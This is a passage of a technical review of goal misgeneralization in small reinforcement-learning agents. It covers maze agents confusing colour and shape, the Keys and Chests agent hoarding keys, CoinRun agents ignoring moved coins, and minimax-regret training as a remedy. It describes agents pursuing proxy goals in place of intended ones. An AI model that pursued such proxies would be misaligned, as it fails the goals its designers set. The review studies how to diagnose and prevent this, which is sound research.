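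To remove these differences, they drew new lines and gems in pure colours and used only 5 by 5 mazes, in which both shapes stay visible. They also removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours.

They measured an agent's preference by how often it reached a given object first. To find the invisible-object baseline, they put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible one on its way to the line about 20% of the time. An object that the agent reaches first in 80% of runs therefore has its full preference. More generally, if an agent sets out for object A with probability *q*, and the same accident rate applies to both objects, it will reach A first with probability

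0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. The average can be misleading, because an agent that does well on most levels but gets stuck on the rest could average 200 steps with a median of 4. They report that this was rare.

This measure counts the steps to either object, so an agent that cannot detect red lines still looks fully capable if it walks straight to the gem.

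The first agent they trained reproduced the original result. It reached the yellow gem before the red line 81% of the time, in 4 steps on average, which is the strongest preference the measure can show.

### Red, green and blue lines

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels. Most kept their skills and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

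When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still took the gem. With a blue line, they all preferred the gem, and some took much longer to reach either object. If the agents had simply favoured colour over shape, changing the line from one wrong colour to another shouldn't have mattered.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from the way a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. In their summary of the work, they compare this to having three eyes, any one of which may be enough for the task. On a black background, an agent could come to prefer a green line as follows:

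1. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, or (255, 255, 0). The training line therefore appears as the same bright line in the red and green channels, and not at all in the blue one.
2. Either channel is enough to find the line, so training rewards a network equally for relying on red, on green or on both. Suppose that one network happens to rely on green.
3. In the test, a green line, (0, 255, 0), looks exactly like the training line in that channel. The yellow gem is equally bright there but has an unfamiliar shape, so the agent goes to the line.
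4. A network that relies on red gets no signal from the green line. It detects only the gem, and goes there.

The third step needs more than a colour channel. A detector that responded to any bright patch of green would treat the green line and the yellow gem alike, and the agent would have no preference. To favour the line, the agent must also be sensitive to shape among the objects that its channel reveals. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each pair of objects:

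| Choice on a black background | Agent relying on red | Agent relying on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both, takes the line | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both, takes the line |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects only the gem |
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

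The textured backgrounds used to train the first 100 agents complicate this result, because their colours are spread unevenly over the three channels and can hide an object more in one channel than in another. To check whether this mattered, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines against the yellow gem were then much more alike, as expected if the backgrounds had caused the difference. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

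A closer test was whether an agent's choice between the green and red lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. According to the table, agents that rely on green should prefer the green line in the first choice and the gem in the second. In a linear regression across the agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (*R*² = 0.56).

That is decent support, though weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. The red line also appears in both tests, so anything that made an agent avoid red lines would link the two results, even if it had nothing to do with colour channels. All of the evidence comes from agents' choices between objects rather than from inside the networks.

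### What the channels leave unexplained

Some agents did not fit the table. Agent-8894 (named after its random seed) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent relying only on green would not have detected the red line, so it should have taken the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this agent learned about both colour and shape, and that shape had more influence on its choices.

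Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because a red line is visible in only one colour channel and the agents could not learn to rely on a different one. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

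Both objects are fully bright in the red channel, so these agents had the information to detect either. By the reasoning above, they should have taken the yellow line, which looks the same as the training line in that channel. Those that took the gem were probably reacting to the green in the yellow line, which the training line never had.

Another result from the same agents points to the same conclusion. When they chose between a red line and a blue or green one, some agents reached the red line first in more than 80% of runs, so they stepped on the other line less often than an agent would by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may perceive blue and green lines as walls, which would mean that they detect the lines but misidentify them.

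Ramanauskas and Şimşek claim to have explained only part of the original behaviour. They warn that the simplified maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn any meaningful generalization, and they expect more complex, image-based agents to have real preferences between colour and shape. In their summary, they mention a reviewer who said the work could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant", and they agree.

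Brown and Young used larger images, with maze squares 16 pixels wide, and found something closer to a real preference, but in the opposite direction. Shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, though the result depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Using a model fitted to 298 agents, Brown and Young estimated how strongly each feature drives generalization at 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls.

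So these networks seem to favour whichever feature stands out most, and probably have no general preference for colour. In the original maze, an object was only one to four pixels in size, so its shape was barely noticeable. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and relied on the large number of training combinations to average out chance differences.

### Same training, different preference

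In the work on yellow lines, two fully capable agents whose training differed only in the random seed had opposite preferences. Agent-3016 preferred the green line to the yellow gem, and Agent-3472 preferred the gem. A researcher who had trained just one of them might have concluded that such agents generalize by shape (from Agent-3016) or by colour (from Agent-3472).

To look for rarer cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each one on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Among the outliers they found:

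- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but went eagerly for purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.

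Over 1,000 levels, chance typically shifts a preference by less than two percentage points, so it can't account for a strong preference like that of Agent-439, even though any search of 512 agents for oddities will find some. Agent-6406's preferences among cyan, yellow and purple ran in a circle, but they all lay between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss the circle as almost surely a statistical artefact.

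They wondered whether similar outliers could exist among the most advanced AI models, where training hundreds of copies to find out would be infeasible. Results from smaller models are mixed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that starting weights and the order of the training data did not affect accuracy under familiar conditions, but could change accuracy out of distribution by more than 90%. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 training runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters and found them largely stable. Only two runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had shown sudden jumps in their training error.

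Those jumps could have been a warning, but van der Wal and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice tests, which would not reveal a difference like the one between Agent-3016 and Agent-3472. These two agents had learned the same task about equally well and differed only when given a choice that never came up in training.

### A crude detector or a different target

The capability reading has a good case here. On this view, the agent has learned a crude detector for the right object. It looks for lines in only one colour channel and misses any that don't appear there. An agent relying on the green channel, for example, walks past a red line because that channel doesn't show it. In the original maze, the line was often missing from the whole image, so even a skilled agent could not have found it. On the capability reading, the agent's apparent preference for gems would be a side effect of its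 failure to detect some lines.

On the goal reading, what the agent detects defines its goal. The agent reaches what it detects in about 4 steps, and during training it detected every yellow line it needed to. The task never required it to recognize red lines, so it is odd to describe it as trying to find them and failing. It is simpler to say that it pursues things that are bright in the green channel, especially line-shaped ones. The agents trained on a red line strengthen this reading because they could detect both objects in the channel they had to use and still chose differently.

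In the cheese maze, Mini and colleagues could distinguish detecting the cheese from going to it, because their mouse often tracked cheese that it then passed by. This may not be possible with the agents trained on lines. If an agent uses its detector only to choose where to go, "it mistakes the gem for its target" and "its target includes gems" predict the same path.

Philosophers of mind have a similar dispute about animals. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* asks what an animal's target-detecting neurons represent, when the candidates include prey, a flying insect, a small target and a black dot. It defines a theory as having an indeterminacy problem if the theory allows several answers where science and common sense support only one. For an animal that eats flies, one can argue that evolution favoured the detector because it found food. For the maze agent, the only comparable evidence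 is its training, which contained only yellow lines.

Further training might help decide between the readings. If an agent relying on green learned to reach red lines after a few examples, it would count as capable of reaching them under Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not try this. Even a clear result would leave open whether the agent was supposed to pursue red lines.

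### What the designer meant

Whether it was supposed to depends on something that the training never specified. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, *U* and *U*′, if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution σ:

Opt(*U*, σ) = Opt(*U*′, σ) for every σ used in training.

Let *U* be "reach the line" and *U*′ be "reach the yellow object". Every training maze contained one object, a yellow line, so the best route was the same under both objectives. No amount of extra training on the same mazes would have separated them. They differ only in the test, where *U* leads to the red line and *U*′ to the yellow gem.

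*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a related concept, the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent acted optimally in every situation it met during training. For the line maze, the set would include rewards for reaching lines, yellow objects, yellow lines, and anything bright in the green channel.

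Training is ambiguous in all of these experiments, but in the line maze the reward also leaves the right choice at test undefined. In CoinRun, the moved coin is still a coin and still gives 10 points, so the reward determines what the agent should have done. The line maze test offers a red line and a yellow gem, but not the yellow line that was rewarded in training, so someone has to decide afterwards which of the two deserves the reward.

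The researchers acknowledge that whether the agent misgeneralized depends on what its designer intended. Koch and colleagues wrote that choosing the yellow star would be undesirable "if it is a gem-collecting agent". Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise say that goal misgeneralization occurred if the designer intended the goal to be a line. The same behaviour was correct generalization if the designer wanted yellow objects, and neither choice was right if the designer wanted only yellow lines.

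The capability reading depends just as much on what the designer wanted. Failing to detect a red line is a missing capability only if the agent should find red lines. If the designer wanted yellow objects, a detector that ignores red lines is working well.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The maze results don't require a conclusion that strong. Anyone can repeat the measurements of how often an agent reaches the gem first and how many steps it takes, but whether to count the choice as an error depends on the observer.

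A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco asked whether objects of the same colour but different shapes would make the agent generalize by shape. A designer could have made the reward distinguish lines from gems by also putting yellow gems in the training mazes and giving no reward for reaching them. An agent that still went for the gem would then have been wrong by the standard it was trained on.

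## Keys and Chests: valuing keys or misjudging how many are needed

In Keys and Chests, unlike in the line maze, the reward determines what the agent should do in the test, because opening a chest is rewarded in both training and the test. The agent can presumably see the chests, since it learned to open them, but it errs by collecting keys it cannot use. On the goal reading, it does this because training led it to value keys for themselves, while on the capability reading it values chests but cannot work out how many keys it needs.

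### Barnett's proposal

Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for Keys and Chests to Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it and can carry any number. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key is used up and the agent earns a reward. Any key opens any chest, and stepping on a chest without a key does nothing.

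Barnett wanted training levels with many chests and few keys. An agent that went from key to key would nearly always run into a chest, so it would get about as much reward as one that planned its route to reach chests. In a test with many keys and few chests, the same agent would get little reward. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which helped people when food was scarce and can harm them now that it is plentiful.

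Barnett also proposed checking the result by writing two programs by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, and seeing which the trained agent resembled. One commenter expected the failure to be more likely if the agent could see only the squares around it, because an agent that saw the whole maze could more easily discover the better policy of going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest.

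### What the agent did

Langosco and colleagues built the game from Heist, another Procgen game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Heist as a game in which the player steals a gem from behind a network of coloured locks, with the player's keys shown in the top right corner of the screen. The new game kept this display. The agent has no memory, so the display is its only direct information about how many keys it is carrying.

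Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the test reversed this ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory display, leaving one or more chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests". Pierucci and colleagues call the result "instrumental goal confusion", since keys are only a means to open chests.

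Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it is less sparse than the intended objective, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. That is probably true only early in training, when an unskilled agent picks up keys but never gets them to a chest. In a level with *n* keys and 2*n* chests, a skilled agent picks up *n* keys and opens *n* chests, so the two events are equally common.

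### Four readings of the same behaviour

The reports from the test fit at least four accounts of the agent:

- Valued keys: the agent pursues keys for themselves, and chests matter less to it or not at all.
- Unrecognized surplus: the agent pursues chests, but it never learned to tell when a key is spare.
- Fixed order: the agent follows a routine of keys first and chests afterwards.
- Mistaken icons: the agent treats the keys in the inventory display as keys that it can still collect.

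The third comes from a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post. The commenter, adamShimi, wondered whether the objective might be to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent opens all the chests when it doesn't get stuck at its inventory, but nobody in the thread answered.

| Reading | Chests opened before all the keys are collected | After the last key | With the inventory display hidden |
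|---|---|---|---|
| Valued keys | Some, if they are on the way | Little reason to open the rest | Still collects spare keys |
| Unrecognized surplus | Some, if they are near | Opens the rest | Still collects spare keys |
| Fixed order | None | Opens the rest | Still collects spare keys |
| Mistaken icons | Depends on what else the agent learned | Heads for the top right corner | No longer gets stuck there |

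The published description is some evidence against a strict fixed order. The agent left the last chest until it had all the keys, but it seems to have opened others along the way. A looser routine, in which the agent opens any chest on its path, would fit better, but it would be hard to distinguish from the first two readings without knowing what the agent did after collecting the last key.

It is plausible that the agent fails to recognize surplus keys, because the training levels contained none. In a training level with *n* keys and 2*n* chests, an agent that has opened *j* chests holds at most *n* − *j* keys, while 2*n* − *j* chests remain. The unopened chests therefore always outnumber the keys it holds by at least *n*. Another key is spare only when the agent already holds as many keys as there are unopened chests. This never happened in training, so the agent had no reason to learn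 to compare the two numbers. In the test, it happens in any level where the agent collects enough keys.

But the same fact also supports the goal reading. If every key in training was worth having, an agent that simply valued keys would never have learned to stop valuing them.

### Chasing the inventory display

Researchers classify this experiment as a failure of goals, but it also includes a perceptual error. The keys shown in the inventory display are ones the agent already has, and they are not in the maze. If the agent heads for them, it has misidentified what is in the image, whatever it values.

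The test probably makes this error more likely. In training, with chests all around, the agent could use most keys soon after picking them up, so it would seldom have seen a long row of icons. In the test, it collects keys faster than it can use them, and the row grows. Because the agent has no memory and the current image doesn't show that it has already been trying for 50 steps to reach that corner, it is likely to keep trying.

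But misidentifying an icon is not enough to explain the behaviour. The icons appear only when the agent is holding keys, and an agent whose goal is to open chests could then go straight to one. To get stuck at the display, it must also tend to fetch another key first. The error can therefore only supplement one of the other readings. It also doesn't explain why the agent collects the real spare keys.

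Langosco and colleagues classify stuck agents inconsistently. In CoinRun, they count getting stuck as a capability failure. In Keys and Chests, an agent that spends the rest of its episode trying to reach its own inventory is also stuck, but they mention this as part of the evidence for a wrong goal. They say only that it happened "occasionally".

### How little a detour costs

Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting all the keys first brings no benefit in the test and lowers the agent's discounted return. The reduction is small. With their discount factor of 0.999 per time step, a detour of 20 steps multiplies the value of a delayed chest by

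0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980,

a loss of about 2%. Even a detour of 100 steps would cost less than 10%.

In training, where no key is spare, a detour can only mean collecting a key earlier than would be ideal. Take an invented level with three usable keys. An agent that alternates between keys and chests opens chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. Another agent collects all three keys first and opens chests at steps 40, 50 and 60. If each chest pays 1, their discounted returns are

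0.999²⁰ + 0.999⁴⁰ + 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 2.88

0.999⁴⁰ + 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 2.85.

The second agent loses about 1%. When the keys are close together, collecting them first may even be the better plan. Training therefore gives an agent very little reason to stop collecting keys early, and no reason to leave a key behind.

These numbers also show why the first two readings are hard to separate. Imagine that the agent in the test holds a key for the last chest and passes a turning to another key, which it can collect only now. Fetching the key would delay opening the chest by 20 steps and reduce the chest's reward by 2%. An agent that valued a key at 3% as much as a chest should make the detour. An agent that valued only chests should also make it if it wrongly estimated a 3% chance that the extra key would open one more. A slight attachment to keys or a small misjudgement is therefore enough to produce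 the detour, and the agent's path is the same in both cases.

Barnett's comparison with hand-written programs would not separate them either. Both would resemble the program that collects keys.

### Whether the lower return shows a failure

Besides describing the agent's behaviour, the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues offers one piece of quantitative evidence, a plot of the agent's average return during training. The return was much lower on the levels with many keys than on the training levels with many chests.

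That comparison depends on how many chests the agent could have opened. Each chest needs a key, so the maximum in any level is the smaller of the two numbers:

maximum number of opened chests = min(keys, chests).

The drop in return does not by itself show that the agent did anything wrong, because the paper gives the ratios of keys to chests but not the numbers. If a training level has 4 keys and 8 chests, the agent can open four chests. It can also open four in a test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, so a lower return there would mean that it performed worse. But a test level with 4 keys and 2 chests has the same ratio and allows only two openings, so even a perfect agent would earn half as much as in training.

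Even if the maximum return was the same in both settings, it would still be unclear why the return fell. Plots of this kind usually show the undiscounted return, which counts a chest the same however late the agent opens it, so an agent that collected every key before opening every chest would lose nothing. A much lower return would mean that the agent left chests unopened because it ran out of time, placed little value on them, or was stuck at the inventory display. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to report the number of unopened chests and what the agent was doing when each episode ended.

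Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the test. An agent that collects useless keys and then opens every chest slightly late hardly meets that requirement, even if it really does value keys. The runs that meet it most clearly may be those in which the agent tried to collect the keys already in its inventory, which are also the runs with the clearest perceptual error.

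### A proxy that pays for keys

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in a form that removes some of these uncertainties. The maze is a 13 by 13 grid, and each opened chest gives a reward of 1. Levels have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. In both cases, the maximum is three opened chests, unless walls cut off necessary objects. An episode ends when the agent has opened that many chests, or after 128 steps.

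They also wrote the suspected wrong goal down as a reward function. For a number *η* between 0 and 1, the proxy pays

1 − *η* for each key and *η* for each chest.

With *η* = 0.5, for example, a key is worth as much as a chest. No agent was trained on this reward. It was used to sort levels by whether an agent pursuing the proxy would do badly on the true goal.

In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues the proxy often behaves much like one that pursues chests alone. It collects keys somewhat too early, but it then still has chests to open. The two goals usually lead to different behavior in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, because the proxy rewards long detours to collect keys that will never open anything. An agent that pursues the proxy also has a reason to put off the third chest, since opening it ends the episode and the agent can then collect no more keys. Langosco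 and colleagues' agent left the last chest until it had all the keys, which is how an agent pursuing this proxy should behave if their episodes ended in the same way.

The sorting is only approximate because it uses the numbers of keys and chests but not their layout. If all ten keys happen to lie on the shortest route through the three chests, collecting them takes no extra steps and the level does not distinguish between the goals. In a level with only three keys, an awkward layout can make collecting them all first a long detour.

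Sorting an agent's mistakes exactly into wrong goals and missing capabilities would require knowing the best order in which to collect keys and open chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests and 5 ways to interleave the two so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest, which makes 21,600 sequences. An agent that picks a poor sequence may just be planning badly, which most people would call a lack of capability. But it doesn't need to find the best sequence to avoid the more obvious mistake of fetching a seventh key to open a third chest.

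### What the sorting can separate

The rebuilt game is most useful for testing whether confusion over icons explains the extra keys. Its symbolic input puts keys in the maze and keys in the inventory in separate layers, so a held key doesn't look like one on the floor. After standard training with few or no levels of the second kind, Abdel Sadek and colleagues still found low returns and large inventories in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. So an agent can collect too many keys without confusing the icons, though that confusion may well have made things worse in the original game.

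Researchers can partly test from an agent's return whether it follows a fixed order, collecting all the keys before opening any chests. A chest opened at the end of a 128-step episode still earns about 88% of its full value, so an agent that collected all the keys and then opened all three chests in time would lose at most about 12% of the available return. A larger loss means that it left chests unopened. An agent with a fixed order could still do that if collecting ten keys used up most of its steps, so they would have to look at individual runs or allow more time.

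The sorting cannot distinguish an agent that values keys from one that doesn't recognize when it has more than it needs. It compares the best behaviour for one reward function with the best behaviour for another. An agent that pursues chests but misjudges how many keys it needs is not behaving optimally for the true goal, and the sorting has no third category for it. If it collects all ten keys, it looks just like an agent that pursues the proxy.

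Abdel Sadek and colleagues' measure of the proxy has the same limit. They report the average number of keys in the agent's inventory, reasoning that an agent carrying more than three keys when there are at most three chests to open is probably prioritizing keys too much. But the agent could do so because it values keys or because it fails to notice that it has enough. The measure also lacks an equivalent of the invisible-object baseline. An agent wandering at random among 10 keys and 3 chests would pick up keys more often than it opened chests, and might end up carrying quite a few.

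One control result gives the capability reading some support. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not reach the usual high return when keys were scarce. They had presumably learned to pursue chests, and every chest still required a key, but they did worse with a ratio of keys to chests they had not seen in training. This suggests that agents learn to handle keys at a particular level of scarcity, and may not learn a general rule for how many they need. It does not show that the agents trained on scarce keys have the right goal.

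The same doubt applies to the shield-collecting agent of Shah and colleagues. It may have come to value shields for their own sake, or it may never have learned that shields are useless once the monsters are gone.

A more direct test would put the agent at a junction, holding enough keys for every remaining chest, with a chest and another key at equal distances in opposite directions. If it went to the chest first, it would be hard to describe as valuing keys above chests. Going to the key first would be less clear evidence, because this delays the chest by so few steps that training may never have taught the agent to avoid the detour. Researchers could then vary the number of keys it holds. If it became less likely to fetch another key as its surplus grew, it would be taking account of its needs to some extent, and miscounting would be the better explanation. If its choice stayed the same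 whether it had one spare key or seven, it could be valuing keys for themselves or ignoring the count.

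## What changes in training show

Another way to study the failure is to change the training levels and see whether it goes away. In CoinRun, small changes are enough.

### How little variation is enough

Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, then tested them all on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Agents trained with a higher percentage of random placements ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. Most of the improvement came from the increase from 0 to 2%. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi noted that 2% was enough to cut the failure rate to about a third.

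Very little reward depends on the levels with moved coins. An agent that ignores coins still collects more than half of the moved ones by accident, so if 2% of its levels had moved coins, it would miss the coin in fewer than 1% of levels. But 2% of 200 million time steps still gives the agent about 4 million steps of practice with moved coins.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. When it could be anywhere in the last 20%, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The coin had only about three possible places in training, because its position varied in steps of 10%. The result is an average over ten training runs with V-MPO, a different learning algorithm from PPO. In their published videos, the retrained agent still dodges monsters and obstacles.

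In the cheese maze, by contrast, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the training region was quite large. One possible reason for the difference is that running right seldom conflicts with collecting coins, whereas a mouse drawn to the corner has to turn away from its usual route when the cheese is on a side branch. Nearly every moved coin lies to the right of the start, so an agent could do well on the test by keeping its rightward bias and learning to go for any coin that comes into view. Good scores on moved coins therefore don't show that the rightward bias has gone.

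adamShimi also noticed that outright capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, became more frequent as more training coins moved. The explanation adamShimi offered was that a few moved coins might teach an agent that it should do something more complicated than go right, without making it competent enough to do it. adamShimi also wondered whether the change in the network's coin features on altered levels might explain part of the increase.

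The way the researchers counted failures could also contribute to the rise in capability failures. A run counts as an objective failure if the agent ignores a coin on a high ledge and reaches the wall, but as a capability failure if it tries for the coin and falls into lava. When an agent starts to pursue coins, some of its runs can therefore move from the first category to the second without any loss of skill. This applies only if the extra capability failures happened on levels with moved coins, which is unclear. The 2021 post presents both rates as test results, while the 2022 paper counts capability failures on levels like those in training.

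### Why the improvement fits both readings

When an agent earns reward for reaching a moved coin, training can adjust every layer of the network that helped it get there. This can teach the network to detect coins away from the wall or, if it already detected them, make the actor respond to that information. Either change produces an agent that collects moved coins, and the published results describe only the finished agents.

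The results rule out a strong version of the capability reading, in which the original agent's images or network kept it from detecting moved coins. Koch and colleagues' agents had the same kind of images and the same type of network, and they learned to collect moved coins. The coin is therefore not too small for such an agent to find, at least in most levels. If the original agent failed to detect moved coins, the cause was what it had learned.

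In these experiments, the researchers trained each agent from random weights on its own mix of levels. They did not retrain an agent that already ignored coins, so we don't know how quickly one would have changed. A quick change could have favoured the goal reading, since giving more weight to an existing coin feature should take less training than building a new one.

Longer training episodes also fixed the shield-collecting problem in Monster Gridworld, but again this doesn't show whether they corrected a wrong goal or supplied a missing capability. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained on 100-step episodes, which include periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

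### A quick-tuning test for CoinRun

Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test, which counts a model as capable of a task if it learns it much faster than from scratch, requires starting with the original agent. Nobody appears to have published such a test for CoinRun. It could work as follows:

1. Take an agent trained with the coin always at the end, and train it briefly on levels with moved coins, using the true reward.
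2. At regular intervals, compare its scores on new levels with the coin visible and with the coin invisible.
3. Give a comparison agent the same extra training.
4. Repeat the procedure with some of the network's layers frozen, meaning that their weights cannot change.

It would be fairer to compare the original agent with one trained on the ordinary levels with the coin invisible than with a network with random weights. The random network would first have to learn to jump and dodge, so the original agent would easily beat it even without having learned anything about coins. The agent trained with invisible coins would already have learned to run to the end of the level. If the original agent learned to collect moved coins much faster than that agent, it would probably have retained something useful about coins.

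Freezing layers could help to show what it had retained:

| Frozen layers | Layers that can change | What fast learning would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Later layers and the actor | The early layers already carried usable information about moved coins, as the goal reading holds |
| Later, including the actor | Early | The actor could already respond to a coin signal but was not receiving one, as the capability reading holds |

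Neither result would be conclusive on its own. Some trace of the coin survives the first few layers of almost any network, so fast learning by the original agent would be evidence only if it learned faster than the comparison agent with the same layers frozen. Researchers would also have to freeze the network at several depths, because the early layers could carry information about the coin that later layers lose. In the second row, the early layers might learn to make a coin look like something else the actor approaches, such as a platform to land on. If the agent learned quickly in both cases, the test would not distinguish between the readings.

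Slow learning would be hard to interpret too. The agent already collects over half of the coins by accident, so reward gives it only a weak signal to change its behavior. Training it to copy an expert, like the one Trinh and colleagues used, would show it more clearly what to do at each step.

### Learning to collect moved coins without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues came fairly close to such a test with an agent that learned to collect moved coins, although the game never rewarded it for collecting one. They call it the ACE agent, after their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it was given information about which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level, at most 2,500 in all.

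The algorithm compared these images with the agent's earlier experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. Once the coin function was chosen, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using that function's estimates in place of the game's reward.

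The ACE agent collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for a scripted player that only heads right. A "prudent" version, which maximized the average of the two candidate functions instead of having a human choose between them, collected it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues also show the ACE agent turning back for a coin that the standard agent leaves behind, so the improvement was not only due to better survival.

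Armstrong and colleagues say the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. It gets none from the game's reward, but it learns from the person's choice which reward function is correct. The prudent version is therefore better evidence for their claim, and its gain over the standard agent was about half as large.

The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it separates the coin from the wall. Readers therefore can't tell which part of the method produced the gain. They also can't tell whether the agent's network already had a coin feature or the algorithm had to create one.

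The result shows that rewards from ordinary levels, together with unrewarded images of moved coins, can be enough to identify the coin as a possible goal. It is weaker evidence about what the standard agent could detect, because ACE may have learned to recognize coins away from the wall while constructing its reward functions.

The short final training is more suggestive, because it lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. If the ACE agent started this phase with the skills it had learned on ordinary levels, it needed little practice to begin pursuing coins, which is some evidence that it was capable of doing so in Shah and colleagues' sense. But Armstrong and colleagues report no comparison with an agent trained from scratch, and they did not freeze any layers. ACE also received the last two images and a marker showing the agent's action, while the standard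 agent received only the current image.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A designer who doesn't know the proxy in advance can't simply add levels that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a training method that looks for such levels automatically. Regret is the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets:

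regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where *V*(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training sets the agent against an adversary, a program that selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that regret low.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can still do badly there by the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average may stop at this policy. Under minimax regret, the policy's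 loss on distinguishing levels matters even if they are rare, because an ideal adversary would select them as often as it liked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

They tested this in three mazes: one with cheese in the corner, Keys and Chests, and one where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy is to reach the dish. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training needed about 10% in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

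The regret-based methods used one of two adversaries. One stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and replayed them, while the other also made small random edits to its levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of these methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. Agents trained with the editing adversary generalized well in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero when the adversary was given each level's true maximum return.

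In practice, the maximum return is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate it from the highest return any agent has achieved in that level during training. In Keys and Chests, the editing adversary did worse than standard training when it used these estimates. An agent seldom does well by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so the estimated maximum was probably too low, making the agent's regret look smaller than it was.

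The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and a way to train in them. If no distinguishing level ever comes up, an adversary that can only replay levels cannot supply one. Some versions of the editing adversary succeeded even when the share of distinguishing levels was zero, because their edits could create them.

These results are more useful for preventing the failure than for explaining it. Regret measures how much return the agent loses, whatever the cause, so the adversary will select levels with spare keys whether the agent values keys or miscounts them. Before Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied regret-based training to goals, researchers had promoted it as a way to improve how capabilities generalize.

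### What earlier training leaves behind

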